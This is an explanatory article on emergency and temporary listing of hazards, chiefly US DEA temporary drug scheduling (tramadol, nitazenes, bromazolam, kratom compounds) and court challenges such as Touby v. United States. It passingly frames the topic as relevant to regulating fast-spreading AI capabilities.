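# Temporary and emergency listing of fast-emerging hazards, from new drugs to AI capabilities

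## What emergency listing is and why ordinary listing is slow

Many laws and treaties control hazards by naming them on a list. The legal duties apply only to the drugs, pesticides or products on the list, however dangerous an unlisted one may be. Listing a substance, product or activity usually takes years, because the authority collects evidence, takes scientific advice and consults the public before any duty applies.

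Emergency listing reverses that order. An authority restricts the hazard first, for a limited time and on limited evidence, and completes the full review while the restriction is in force. National drug laws, the UN drug conventions and EU product law all contain such procedures. The issue now arises for AI because a new capability can spread within months of a model's release, while a full regulatory review may take longer. In June 2026, a United States order similarly took two AI models offline before they were reviewed.

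### Control by list

The main drug list in the United States is in the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. Nearly all the duties and penalties in the Act depend on how it classifies a substance, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview, *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025). The Act sorts substances into five schedules, from schedule I, which has the strictest controls and holds drugs with no accepted medical use, to schedule V, which has the lightest controls. Some substances with obvious potential for abuse are on none of the schedules. The Act excludes alcohol and tobacco by name. As of January 2025, it also did not cover kratom, a tropical leaf with stimulant or sedative effects, although the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which keeps the schedules, called it a drug of concern.

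Tramadol, a common opioid painkiller, illustrates what a listing does. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1995, and for nineteen years it was an ordinary prescription medicine under federal law, outside the schedules. Doctors wrote nearly 40 million prescriptions for it in 2012. DEA's final rule, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014), put it in schedule IV from 18 August 2014.

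Patients could still get the drug after that date, but almost everyone else who handled it had new obligations. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and researchers needed a DEA registration, and anyone without one had to surrender their stock or transfer it to a registered holder. Registered holders had to count their stock on the first day and every two years afterwards, keep records, store the drug under set security rules and sell it only in commercial containers marked "C-IV". Prescriptions now expired after six months and allowed at most five refills. Violations carried administrative, civil or criminal penalties. The DEA estimated that the rule affected about 1.5 million registrations.

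American law partly covers drugs that are not yet listed. If an unlisted substance is meant for human consumption and closely resembles a schedule I or II drug in structure or effect, prosecutors can treat it as a schedule I drug. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) explains that the Justice Department has described such cases as fact-intensive and burdensome, because each one raises new questions about the substance's chemistry and effects. Prosecutors don't have to argue those questions when a drug is already listed.

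### The stages of an ordinary listing

Most listing systems have the same five stages. Somebody notifies the authority of a hazard, scientists review the evidence, the authority consults the people affected, it decides, and the decision takes effect after a delay. This process took almost nine years for tramadol. The dates below come from the final rule and the earlier proposal, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2013). The table lists the drafting of the proposal separately because it took so long.

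| Stage | What happened with tramadol | Time | Whom or what it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Four petitions reached the DEA in October and November 2005; it gathered data and sent them to the health department in April 2007 | about 17 months | The public's right to raise a hazard; the agencies' time, against weak claims |
| Scientific review | The health department answered in September 2010; the DEA finished its own analysis in February 2011 | about 46 months | Patients and researchers, against a listing without medical grounds |
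| Drafting | The DEA published its proposal in November 2013 | about 33 months | The rule itself, against a later court challenge |
| Consultation | The comment period ran to January 2014 | 2 months | Patients and the firms that must comply |
| Decision | The DEA published the final rule on 2 July 2014 | 6 months | Everyone whom the rule binds, since a court can review the reasons |
| Entry into force | The controls applied from 18 August 2014 | about 7 weeks | Firms and pharmacies that must relabel and secure their stock |

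About nine-tenths of the time passed before the public saw a proposal. Consultation, which people most often blame for slow rulemaking, took two months. An emergency procedure that dropped the comment period but still required scientific review before the restriction would have saved very little time.

The review is slow partly because the Act gives it power over the DEA's decision. The FDA, acting for the health department, assesses eight factors, including the drug's pharmacology, pattern of abuse, risk to public health and tendency to cause dependence. Its scientific findings bind the DEA, which may not list a drug if the FDA recommends against control, so a law enforcement agency cannot restrict a medicine on its own judgement. Disagreement about the merits accounted for a good part of the ten years it took to move hydrocodone combination painkillers to a stricter schedule. The DEA asked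 for a recommendation in 2004, and in 2008 the health department advised leaving them where they were. Congress then ordered a public meeting, an FDA panel voted 19 to 10 for the stricter schedule in 2013, and the DEA made the change in October 2014 after receiving 573 comments, according to RAPS (2016), the professional society for regulatory affairs.

The tramadol consultation was smaller. The DEA received 27 comments, 16 in favour and 9 against, and no request for a hearing. An association of consulting pharmacists feared that nurses in care homes would no longer be able to phone orders to the pharmacy. Drug distributors asked for at least 120 days to adapt their security and 180 days to sell stock with the old label. The DEA allowed 45 days for everything instead of the usual 30, and noted that wholesalers sell their stock in about 32 days on average.

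It is hard to say how typical nine years is. The Congressional Research Service cites a court opinion that gives the same average for petitions to reclassify a drug, but the figure came from the plaintiffs in that case. The Service's example of a relatively quick proceeding is the marijuana review that President Biden ordered in October 2022, which led to a proposal in May 2024 but no final rule by January 2025.

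Listing can go faster where the evidence already exists and a deadline applies. A company cannot sell a newly approved medicine that needs scheduling until the DEA has scheduled it, so delays keep the medicine from patients. The average wait grew from 49 days in 1997–1999 to 238 days in 2009–2013, according to Epilepsy Foundation figures cited in JD Supra's *Bringing Predictability and Speed to DEA*, a legal commentary. In 2015 the U.S. Congress gave the Attorney General 90 days to issue an interim rule for such drugs. New street drugs usually lack the studies that a medicine has already gone through to win approval.

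Treaties add a further delay, because states have to agree and then adjust their own laws. The Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that last for years and travel far from where people use them. Its review committee screens a proposal, writes a risk profile and then evaluates the options for managing the risk, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *How does the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC) review chemicals?* The EU proposed listing the insecticide chlorpyrifos in 2021, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*, an industry report. The parties agreed to list it at their meeting of April and May 2025, with a long list of time-limited exemptions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The listing is due to enter into force on 9 October 2026, a year after the formal notice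 to governments, according to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*, a briefing from an agricultural trade association. The stage from agreement to entry into force would therefore take about seventeen months, and India secured a five-year exemption on top of that.

### Restricting first

An emergency listing imposes the restriction first and goes through most of these stages afterwards. Congress gave the DEA this power in 1984 in response to "designer drugs", which chemists had altered just enough to fall outside the schedules. The DEA used it in October 1985 against eight variants of the opioid fentanyl, and its *Correction of Code of Federal Regulations* (2010) describes how that order ended.

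Seven features are enough to describe any emergency listing and to compare legal systems. The right-hand column shows them for the 1985 order.

| Feature | Question | The 1985 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What must the authority find before it may act? | That control is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety |
| Who decides | Which office issues the order? | The DEA Administrator |
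| Evidence | How much proof does the authority need? | Appearance on the illicit market, and a chemical structure like that of listed drugs |
| Scope | Does the order name single items, or is it a class-wide order, which covers every substance that fits a structural description, including substances nobody has made yet? | Eight named compounds |
| Duration | When is the sunset, the date on which the order lapses unless someone extends it or makes it permanent? | After one year, with a possible six months more |
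| Review | Who examines the evidence afterwards? | The DEA, with laboratory studies from two medical schools |
| Way out | Does the order end in lapse, extension or permanence? | Lapse for two compounds; extension and then permanent control for the others |

The features depend on one another. In 1985 the DEA often had no biological data on the compounds it restricted and inferred their effects from their structure. Such thin evidence is easier to defend when the order is short and someone is testing the compounds in the meantime. But a short order also leaves less time for the review. The DEA had a year to decide whether to keep restricting each substance, and it first had to have many of them synthesised because nobody had studied them and no laboratory had a supply. Congress has since lengthened the periods. The DEA still uses the procedure regularly. Its *Schedules of Controlled Substances*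 (2025), for instance, is a temporary order on seven nitazenes, which belong to a family of potent synthetic opioids.

### The two errors

An authority that has to act before it knows enough risks either restricting something harmless or acting after something harmful has spread.

The 1985 order contains a clear case of the first error. Two of its eight compounds, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, had turned up in street samples alongside other fentanyl variants, most likely as leftovers from making those variants. Tests at the University of Michigan and the Medical College of Virginia found both "essentially inactive". The DEA let their listing lapse on 29 November 1986, after they had spent a year in the strictest schedule with no evidence of abuse potential, but it forgot to delete the entries from the federal code until June 2010. Some states have also controlled the two compounds under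 their own laws, which a federal lapse does not affect.

The tramadol case comes closer to the second error. Estimated emergency-room visits from non-medical use rose from 4,849 in 2004 to 16,251 in 2010, while the 2005 petitions were still under review. Those counts may make the delay look worse than it was, because they don't account for how many people were using the drug as prescribed. When the DEA adjusted for prescriptions, it found a rate similar to that of propoxyphene, a painkiller already in schedule IV.

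Suppose a new drug has 100 users when its review begins and the number doubles every three months, so that after *t* months it has 100 × 2^(*t*/3) users. If the review took two months, the drug would have about 159 users when it ended. A two-year review would allow eight doublings, bringing the number to 25,600, about 160 times as many.

Now suppose the authority does not know whether the drug is harmful. It can restrict the drug at month two and use the other 22 months for the full review, or leave the drug alone until the review is done. If the drug is harmful, waiting adds 25,441 users, each counted as one unit of harm. If it is harmless, the restriction does, say, 100 units of harm a month to legitimate users, or 2,200 units by the time the authority completes the review and lifts it. Restricting first then does less expected harm whenever the probability that the drug is harmful is above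 2,200 ÷ (2,200 + 25,441), or about 8 per cent.

If the drug and the evidence are the same but a mistaken restriction stays in force for twenty years because nobody lifts it, the loss from the mistake rises to 24,000 units. The authority should then wait unless it thinks harm is at least about 49 per cent likely. An authority can therefore act on much weaker evidence when its restrictions expire on a known date.

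The example assumes that the restriction stops all further spread, which few restrictions do. If it prevented only a tenth of the new users, the threshold in the reversible case would rise from 8 to about 46 per cent. The example also assumes very fast growth, whereas tramadol visits doubled about every three and a half years between 2004 and 2010. At that pace, the problem would grow by about half during a two-year review.

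## United States temporary scheduling: the nitazene orders of 2025

The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984 created the power used in the 1985 order, known as temporary scheduling, which is in section 811(h) of title 21 of the United States Code. The Synthetic Drug Abuse Prevention Act of 2012 doubled the original term to two years, with a possible third. The DEA now has up to three years to complete an ordinary listing while the drug is under control, but a mistaken order can also do harm during that time.

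In 2025 the DEA issued two temporary scheduling orders against nitazenes, which had reached the illicit market in 2019. The law lets it issue such an order as soon as 30 days after public notice. It issued one 111 days after notice and the other 332 days after.

### From finding to order

The Attorney General has delegated the power to schedule drugs temporarily to the DEA Administrator, who must find that putting a drug in schedule I is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or seizures for that finding. The Administrator must consider three of the eight factors that an ordinary listing requires: the history and current pattern of the drug's abuse, the scope, duration and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health. Evidence of smuggling, illicit manufacture or diversion from lawful suppliers counts toward these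 factors. Assessing most of the five omitted factors, such as the drug's pharmacology and its tendency to cause dependence, would take laboratory or clinical work.

The DEA then writes to the health department, which checks whether the FDA has approved the drug or allowed clinical trials of it. The DEA also publishes a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, explaining its grounds. At least 30 days must pass after both the letter and the notice before the DEA may issue the order. The order takes effect on the day it is published and lasts two years. The DEA can extend it by up to one year, but only if it has begun ordinary listing proceedings by then; otherwise the drug comes off the schedule.

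| | Temporary scheduling | Ordinary listing |
|---|---|---|
| Factors considered | Three | Eight |
| Role of the health department | The DEA must consider its comments | Its scientific findings bind the DEA, and it can block a listing |
| Role of the public | 30 days' notice, with no right to a hearing | Comments, and a hearing on request |
| Schedules available | Schedule I only | Any of the five |
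| Duration | Two years, plus up to one | Indefinite |
| Review in court | The Act excludes it for the order itself | Available |

The DEA argues that it does not have to take public comments, because Congress told it to act by "order" and the duty to take comments applies to rules. It adds that even if the duty applied, the urgency of the situation would excuse it.

Ordinary scheduling remains slow for street drugs. The DEA asked the health department to evaluate 4-FA, a synthetic stimulant, in September 2019 and received the evaluation in March 2021. The Federal Register document recounting this history appeared almost five years later, in January 2026 (DEA, 2026).

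### Seven nitazenes, October 2025

Chemists at the Swiss company Chemical Industries Basel first made nitazenes in the 1950s as possible painkillers, but no country ever approved one. Between August 2020 and July 2024 the DEA temporarily listed ten of them in three orders. Seven others turned up in seized drugs and biological samples in 2023 and 2024.

The DEA wrote to the health department about the seven nitazenes on 15 April 2025. The department replied on 20 May that it knew of no approved product or permitted trial involving them and did not object to temporary scheduling. The DEA published the notice of intent on 26 June, which made an order possible from late July. The order came on 15 October, 111 days after the notice and 183 days after the DEA's letter. It runs until 15 October 2027.

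The evidence varied a good deal among the seven. The table gives the forensic laboratory reports on seized drugs, and the toxicology cases from 2024.

| Nitazene | Laboratory reports since 2023 | States | Toxicology cases in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-desethyl etonitazene | 114 | 14 | 11 |
| Methylenedioxynitazene | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Ethyleneoxynitazene | 14 | 5 | None cited |
| N,N-dimethylamino etonitazene | 12 | 4 | None cited |
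| N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| N-desethyl protonitazene | 9 | 6 | 7, plus 11 as a breakdown product |
| 5-methyl etodesnitazene | 4 | 1 | 6 |

One compound accounts for 114 of the 184 laboratory reports. N,N-dimethylamino etonitazene was found in people only in two hair samples, from a study testing a detection method. The 11 cases involving N-desethyl protonitazene are weak evidence that people took that drug, because the body also produces it when it breaks down protonitazene. Those people may have taken only protonitazene, which was already in schedule I.

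The DEA reported "at least 37 toxicology cases" for five of the seven drugs. The underlying reports cover death investigations, nonfatal poisonings and driving under the influence. The DEA attributed numerous deaths to nitazenes as a family but gave no separate death count for these seven. It also conceded that laboratory reports are not direct evidence of abuse, though they support an inference of it.

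The DEA therefore based its case for danger largely on the compounds' similarity to nitazenes already in schedule I. Tests done for the DEA by the Department of Veterans Affairs found that all seven act on the same opioid receptor as those nitazenes. Drugs that activate this receptor can cause addiction and slow breathing. The order contains no potency figures, although a general DEA information page, *Nitazenes*, says that drugs in this family can be as potent as fentanyl or more so. The receptor tests were still better evidence than the DEA had for its 1985 order, which included two inactive compounds that such a test would probably have identified.

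From 15 October, anyone who made, sold, imported or possessed the seven drugs without authorisation could be prosecuted. The ordinary schedule I penalties apply during a temporary order. Distribution carries up to 20 years in prison, or 20 years to life if someone dies from the drug, and a first offence of simple possession carries up to one year.

Laboratories without a schedule I registration had to stop work on the seven compounds the day the order took effect, and either apply for a registration or surrender their stock. Registered laboratories had 30 days to adjust their labels, inventories and records, but the security rules applied to them immediately. By contrast, handlers of tramadol had been given 45 days before any of their new duties began.

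This is a drawback because someone has to study the compounds before the temporary order runs out. It was probably a small one for these seven, since nobody had permission to test them in patients, but it is larger for drugs with a research programme behind them. In August 2026 the DEA moved to list SR-17018, an experimental opioid that came out of publicly funded work on safer treatments for pain and dependence. In *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement*, Jaster (2026) warned on behalf of the advocacy group Students for Sensible Drug Policy that the listing could obstruct that work.

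### Two nitazenes and a UN vote

The order of 15 August 2025 covered two other nitazenes, N-pyrrolidino metonitazene and N-pyrrolidino protonitazene. By then the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the body that decides which drugs the UN conventions cover, had already voted to list both. The dates explain why an emergency measure came after the treaty decision:

- 7 December 2023: the DEA notifies the health department, which has no objection two weeks later.
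- 17 September 2024: the DEA publishes its notice of intent.
- 21 November 2024: the World Health Organization recommends that the UN list both drugs.
- 12 March 2025: the Commission votes to list them.
- 24 March 2025: the DEA notifies the health department again, because its first answer is by now 15 months old.
- 9 June 2025: the UN formally tells the United States about the vote.
- 11 June 2025: the health department again has no objection.
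- 15 August 2025: the temporary order takes effect.

Although the DEA had started before the UN, it finished later. The UN vote did not make the drugs illegal in the United States, because a treaty listing only obliges the government to control a drug under its own law. That obligation began with the formal notification in June, when the temporary order was almost ready.

The DEA cited only the imminent hazard to justify the August order. It could apparently have gone straight to a permanent listing after 9 June, because American law has a shortcut for drugs that the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires the United States to control. The DEA did not explain why it chose a temporary order, but one practical advantage was that the health department had already replied and the 30-day wait had long since passed.

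By August 2023, two years before the order, investigators had found N-pyrrolidino protonitazene in 16 deaths in seven American states. Most of those people had taken other drugs too, and fentanyl was present in 55 per cent of the 20 American and British deaths in the alert, so the counts don't establish that the nitazene killed them. The count of laboratory reports for the two drugs rose from 123 in November 2024 to 284 the following August, though some of that increase may be late reporting of earlier seizures.

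In January 2026, the DEA used the treaty shortcut to move both drugs from temporary to permanent control in schedule I. Its final order was published on 12 January and took effect on 11 February. The shortcut applies "without regard to" the ordinary findings and procedures, so there was no rulemaking or hearing. The temporary order had been in force for 180 days of its two years, and the health department did not carry out the full eight-factor evaluation that such an order is supposed to leave time for. In October 2024, the World Health Organization's expert committee had conducted the scientific review that preceded permanent control.

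### The single-drug orders of 2026

Bromazolam is a benzodiazepine sedative that sellers often press into tablets that look like prescription alprazolam (Xanax). In March 2024 the UN Commission also voted to list it under the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971. The same shortcut did not apply, because it covers only treaties that were in force in October 1970. For the 1971 convention, American law requires a separate consultation between the health department and the Attorney General. Unless that consultation leads to a temporary order, permanent control has to go through the ordinary procedure. The DEA therefore turned to section 811(h).

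Police first encountered bromazolam in the United States in 2016, and reports rose sharply from 2021. The health department cleared a temporary order in June 2024 and again in July 2025. The DEA gave notice in December 2025 and issued the order on 16 March 2026. By then it had 16,614 laboratory reports from all 50 states, and its toxicology programme had recorded 201 deaths. Fentanyl was present in 78 per cent of the programme's 259 cases, and bromazolam was the only psychoactive drug involved in at least four deaths.

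The UN had put bromazolam in the least restrictive of the 1971 convention's four schedules, alongside many prescription sedatives. The DEA's temporary order put it in schedule I, with heroin, because temporary orders can only use that schedule. An emergency listing may therefore be much stricter than the permanent one that follows, and the people subject to the stricter controls have no hearing in the meantime.

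The next order covered 2-fluorodeschloroketamine, a chemical relative of the anaesthetic ketamine. The DEA gave notice in January 2026, and the order has been in force since 22 May (DEA, 2026). South Carolina then listed the drug in July under a statute that ties state schedules to federal ones (South Carolina Department of Public Health, *Placement of 2-fluorodeschloroketamine in Schedule I of Controlled Substances*, 2026).

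O-desmethyltramadol is a harder case. The liver converts tramadol into this substance, which produces most of tramadol's opioid effect. Illicit manufacturers now make it directly. The DEA published its notice on 24 June 2026 and, according to the DEA (2026) list of regulatory actions, the order on 12 August. A correction followed on 9 October.

The first American seizures of O-DSMT date from 2011, and laboratories had reported 148 by May 2026, about ten a year. The deaths the DEA described in most detail included nine in Sweden in 2009 and 2010, among people who had taken the drug mixed with kratom. *DEA Plans Emergency Ban for O-DSMT, Active Compound in Tramadol*, an article in Filter, a magazine critical of drug prohibition, called the evidence of a public health concern limited.

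The DEA answers that many laboratories cannot test for O-desmethyltramadol, and that it binds to the opioid receptor about 700 times as strongly as tramadol does. That ratio overstates the difference in effect. In a trial with 103 healthy volunteers, 20 milligrams of O-desmethyltramadol relieved pain about as well as 50 milligrams of tramadol. The evidence supports a finding that the drug can kill, but there is much less evidence on why the hazard became imminent in 2026, fifteen years after the first seizures and a year after the health department had cleared the order.

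### Kratom: a withdrawal and a return

Public opposition has stopped a temporary order at least once. In 2016 the DEA gave notice that it would list mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH), the two main active compounds of the kratom leaf. Many people used kratom, some to manage pain or opioid withdrawal. The DEA withdrew the notice after receiving numerous comments and did not control either compound, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances*. The law did not require the DEA to answer those comments, but the notice period gave users of a widely sold product time to organise, which buyers of nitazenes are unlikely to do.

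The DEA targeted kratom again in July 2026, but more narrowly. By then shops and websites were selling concentrated or chemically altered kratom products as flavoured tablets and liquid shots. The DEA (2026) announced one notice covering 7-OH above a set threshold, but not mitragynine, the leaf's main compound. The other notice covered three related opioids: mitragynine pseudoindoxyl, MGM-15 and MGM-16. The order on those three took effect on 26 August.

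The DEA acknowledged that MGM-16 was not yet on the consumer market and relied on its potency, on online posts by people who wanted to take it, and on a vendor's page that announced it for future sale. The DEA has thus made the same finding of imminent hazard for bromazolam, with 16,614 laboratory reports, and for MGM-16, with no consumer sales. Acting that early can prevent a market from forming, which is the purpose of an emergency listing. But the more an authority relies on prediction, the more often it will list drugs that would never have spread, and nobody can later count how many listings prevented a market from forming.

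The August order soon needed revision. It treated mitragynine pseudoindoxyl as synthetic, unlike the compounds found in the leaf, but in October the health department advised that some natural kratom may also contain traces of it. The Justice Department announced new notices with limits for the compound and 7-OH, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States* (2026). Control would apply if the combined amount of the two in a product exceeded one milligram per gram of solid or per millilitre of liquid, or if it exceeded 1% of the amount of mitragynine.

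The DEA published the new notices on 14 October, seven weeks after the August order. Until the DEA replaces that order, it applies to mitragynine pseudoindoxyl with no threshold, so it may cover some ordinary kratom products. The DEA had not yet issued an order on 7-OH when the Justice Department made its announcement.

### How often the DEA uses the power, and how orders end

The DEA issued at least 11 temporary orders on at least 31 substances between August 2020 and August 2026. Four of the orders came in 2026. These are minimum counts, based on orders cited in the DEA's recent documents, which give no running total. The table covers the six most recent orders.

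| Drug | Notice | Order | Days between | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nitazenes | 17 September 2024 | 15 August 2025 | 332 | Permanent since 11 February 2026 |
| Seven nitazenes | 26 June 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 111 | Temporary, to October 2027 |
| Bromazolam | 15 December 2025 | 16 March 2026 | 91 | Temporary, to March 2028 |
| 2-fluorodeschloroketamine | 20 January 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 122 | Temporary, to May 2028 |
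| O-desmethyltramadol | 24 June 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 49 | Temporary, to August 2028 |
| Three kratom-related opioids | 6 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 51 | Temporary, to August 2028, with new notices pending |

The intervals in the table leave out the time before the notice, which is often longer. Counting from the DEA's first letter to the health department, the process took 183 days for the seven nitazenes, 254 for the kratom-related opioids, 442 for O-desmethyltramadol, 617 for the two nitazenes and 640 for bromazolam. The health department's first answers took between two and five weeks, and most of the remaining time passed inside the DEA. For example, the notice for bromazolam came almost 18 months after the department first cleared it. Section 811(h) sets a minimum wait but no maximum, so it does not require the DEA to act quickly.

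At least five of the 31 substances are now permanently in schedule I. Two are the nitazenes that went through the treaty shortcut. The other three are isotonitazene, metonitazene and protonitazene, which the DEA still described as schedule I drugs in October 2025, after the three-year limit on their temporary orders had passed. Another 14 were still under temporary control in autumn 2026. The outcome for the remaining 12 is unclear from the documents, so there is no reliable way to calculate from them how often temporary control becomes permanent.

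They record no recent lapse like that of the two inactive fentanyl variants in 1986. That may be because the DEA now chooses its targets better, or because once a drug is in schedule I, few people have both a reason to contest the listing and the means to produce evidence against it.

The DEA has also used the third year. A December 2023 temporary order on CUMYL-PEGACLONE, a synthetic cannabinoid, would have lapsed in December 2025, but the DEA (2025) extended it to 12 December 2026. The law allows no second extension, so control under that order ends then unless the DEA has already made it permanent.

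## Touby v. United States and later court challenges

Once the DEA publishes a temporary scheduling order, making or selling the drug becomes a crime that can lead to years in prison, even though Congress never voted on that drug and the people affected had no right to a hearing. Defendants have argued since the 1980s that the Constitution does not let Congress give officials that much power. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Touby v. United States* (1991), which is still the main authority for temporary scheduling. Defendants have had more success in showing that the DEA skipped a required step.

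### The Toubys' conviction

In 1987 the DEA temporarily put 4-methylaminorex, a stimulant known as "Euphoria", in schedule I. While the order was in force, DEA agents with a search warrant found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A jury convicted the couple, and he received 42 months in prison and she 27, according to *United States v. Touby*, the 1990 ruling in which the Third Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, upheld their convictions. The DEA later made the listing permanent, but the Toubys' guilt depended entirely on the temporary order.

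Their lawyer, Joel Klein, opened his Supreme Court argument by saying the statute gave the Attorney General "unchecked power". He argued that Congress had given away its power to define crimes, that the Attorney General could not pass that power on to the DEA, and that the Act's ban on court review removed a check the Constitution requires.

### The power to define crimes

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The Supreme Court derived the nondelegation doctrine from this, under which Congress may not transfer its lawmaking power to another branch. Because Congress cannot settle every detail itself, the Court lets it leave decisions to officials if the statute gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a phrase from a 1928 case about customs duties.

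Most statutes pass this test easily. By 1991 the Court had accepted laws that required officials to recover "excessive profits" on military contracts, to set "fair and equitable" prices and to license broadcasters in the "public interest". It has struck down laws for lack of an intelligible principle only twice, both times in 1935. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023), a law review article critical of how treaties shape American drug schedules, describes the two laws. One gave the President discretion to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits. The other let trade associations propose codes of fair competition for the President to enforce.

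The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, but argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when an official's rule can send people to prison. Justice O'Connor, who wrote the opinion, admitted that earlier cases were unclear on this point. She did not decide the question because she thought the Act's limits would satisfy a stricter rule too.

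Most of those limits come from section 811(h): the hazard finding, the three factors, the 30-day notice and the letter to the health department. O'Connor added one from section 812(b) of the Act, which forbids putting a drug in any schedule without the findings for that schedule. So before issuing a temporary order, the DEA must also find that the drug has a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety for use under medical supervision.

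The government had conceded that these findings apply to temporary orders. Three years earlier, Judge Boochever (1988) had written for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Emerson* that section 811(h) "requires no findings at all". Although the Toubys lost their case, the concession narrowed the temporary scheduling power because later defendants could hold the DEA to three more findings.

The couple also objected that the Attorney General would both define the crime and prosecute it, with no veto for the health department. The Court answered that the separation of powers concerns how power is divided among Congress, the President and the courts. Both the Attorney General and the health secretary report to the President, so Congress could give the power to either.

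Justice Marshall agreed in a separate opinion, which Justice Blackmun joined. He added that the constitutional guarantee of due process limits how far one official may combine prosecution with other functions. The Toubys had not raised a due process objection, so the Court did not rule on it.

### The MDMA cases and the missing delegation

The Court briefly rejected the claim that the Attorney General could not delegate the power to the DEA. The Act lets him delegate "any of his functions" under it to any officer or employee of the Justice Department, and section 811(h) makes no exception. In earlier cases, defendants had argued instead that he had never made the delegation, and some had won.

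Those cases came out of the DEA's 1985 order on MDMA, the drug sold as ecstasy. The DEA was already working on an ordinary listing, and a World Health Organization committee had recommended control in April, according to *United States v. Pees*, a ruling on the same order. On 31 May the DEA published a notice that included the temporary order itself, effective 1 July.

In *United States v. Caudle* (1987), the Fifth Circuit held the MDMA order ineffective because the DEA had not given the required 30 days' notice before issuing it. Sellers had a month's warning before the controls began, but that warning came after the DEA had issued the order.

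The other defect was in the Attorney General's delegation of authority to the DEA. In 1973 the Attorney General had delegated his functions under the 1970 drug laws to the agency. Congress created temporary scheduling in 1984, but nobody had updated the delegation to include this power when the DEA issued the MDMA order.

In *U.S. v. Spain* (Judge Seth, 1987), the Tenth Circuit addressed this gap in the appeal of a man who had pleaded guilty to possessing a drug with intent to distribute it. The court held that the 1973 delegation did not cover the new power, as a later Tenth Circuit opinion confirms. It considered the DEA a "technical group" that was not competent to judge an imminent danger to the public, and it doubted that Congress had meant to let the Attorney General delegate the decision at all.

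In *Emerson*, three men had pleaded guilty to MDMA charges on condition that they could appeal. The Ninth Circuit held that section 811(h) was constitutional, but it reversed the convictions by two votes to one because the DEA had lacked authority to issue the temporary scheduling order. Judge Boochever reasoned that the 1973 delegation covered a power subject to public hearings, a review of eight factors and binding scientific advice. Temporary scheduling had few of those safeguards, so the Attorney General had to delegate it explicitly.

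Judge Wiggins dissented, writing that the 1984 law had amended the 1970 Act and that the Attorney General plainly wanted the DEA to use the new power. The defendants also knew that MDMA was on the schedule.

Wiggins had a point about the practical stakes. On 1 July 1987, twelve days before the *Spain* ruling, the Attorney General had amended the regulation to cover later changes to the drug laws. This amendment is probably why the Toubys had to argue that Congress forbade the delegation altogether. The notice problem was also easy to avoid, since the DEA only had to wait 30 days before issuing an order.

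These courts freed people who had admitted selling the drug because the DEA had not followed the procedure, so the agency has a strong reason to get its dates and signatures right. But neither defect concerned whether MDMA was dangerous. The courts examined the classification itself only after the DEA made the listing permanent in November 1986. The DEA had chosen schedule I even though an administrative law judge had held hearings and recommended schedule III. A doctor challenged that decision. In 1987, when MDMA had been under control for about two years, the First Circuit set the decision aside because the DEA had misread the legal criteria.

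### Who can get a court to review an order

Under section 811(h), a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review". The Toubys argued that an intelligible principle is useless if no court can check whether the agency followed it. The Supreme Court replied that the Act allows review of permanent listings, so the bar on review only postpones a challenge, by up to 18 months under the law at the time. It added that a person facing criminal charges may challenge the temporary order as a defence.

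Marshall considered the second answer essential. He wrote that because criminal law affects liberty so severely, the Act would be unconstitutional if defendants could not challenge the substance of the order. The Ninth Circuit had allowed constitutional challenges in *Emerson*, but it thought Congress could prevent courts from checking whether an order complied with the Act. The majority in *Touby* did not have to decide whether Congress could do this, because the government accepted that defendants could raise the issue.

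This arrangement works better for people who break an order than for people who obey it. A laboratory that surrenders its samples, or a shop that clears its shelves, is not prosecuted and so cannot challenge the order as a defence. It must either wait for the permanent listing or violate the order and risk a sentence of up to 20 years. If the DEA lets the order lapse, as it did with the two inactive fentanyl variants in 1986, there is no permanent listing to challenge.

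The wait has also become longer, since a temporary order can now last three years. O'Connor relied on a Senate estimate that ordinary scheduling typically took 6 to 12 months, but tramadol and the stimulant 4-FA took years. The Court did not say how closely a trial judge should examine the DEA's evidence, which matters when a defence at trial is the only early check.

### Fair notice and drugs that the order does not name

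Due process requires a law to give a "person of ordinary intelligence" a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits. Temporary orders take effect on the day they are published in the Federal Register, which few people who use or sell drugs read. The usual reply is that Congress has made publication there count as notice to everyone a regulation affects. The notice of intent also gives at least 30 days' warning.

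The objection is harder to answer when the order does not name the drug. In January 2015 a Nevada drug task force learned that Micah Kelly was selling large amounts of what it believed was MDMA. An undercover officer bought about 140 grams from him, and police found another 306 grams when they arrested him at a third meeting. Laboratory tests identified the powder as ethylone.

The DEA never listed ethylone by name in a temporary order. In March 2014 it temporarily listed ten synthetic cathinones, stimulants often sold as "bath salts". One was butylone, and the order also covered its "optical, positional, and geometric isomers", which are molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. Ethylone is a positional isomer of butylone, with one group of atoms in a different place.

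In *United States v. Kelly*, Kelly argued that the DEA had to name each isomer and make findings about it. Judge Tallman (2017), writing for the Ninth Circuit, rejected this argument. He reasoned that the Act's definition of hallucinogens in schedule I already includes their isomers, so findings about butylone were enough. The DEA had cited two deaths after people took butylone or a mixture containing it. Congress had also written the 1984 law with an eye to chemists who switched isomers to escape prosecution, and the scheme would "collapse" if the DEA had to study every variation. Kelly had notice because the order listed butylone's isomers as a group.

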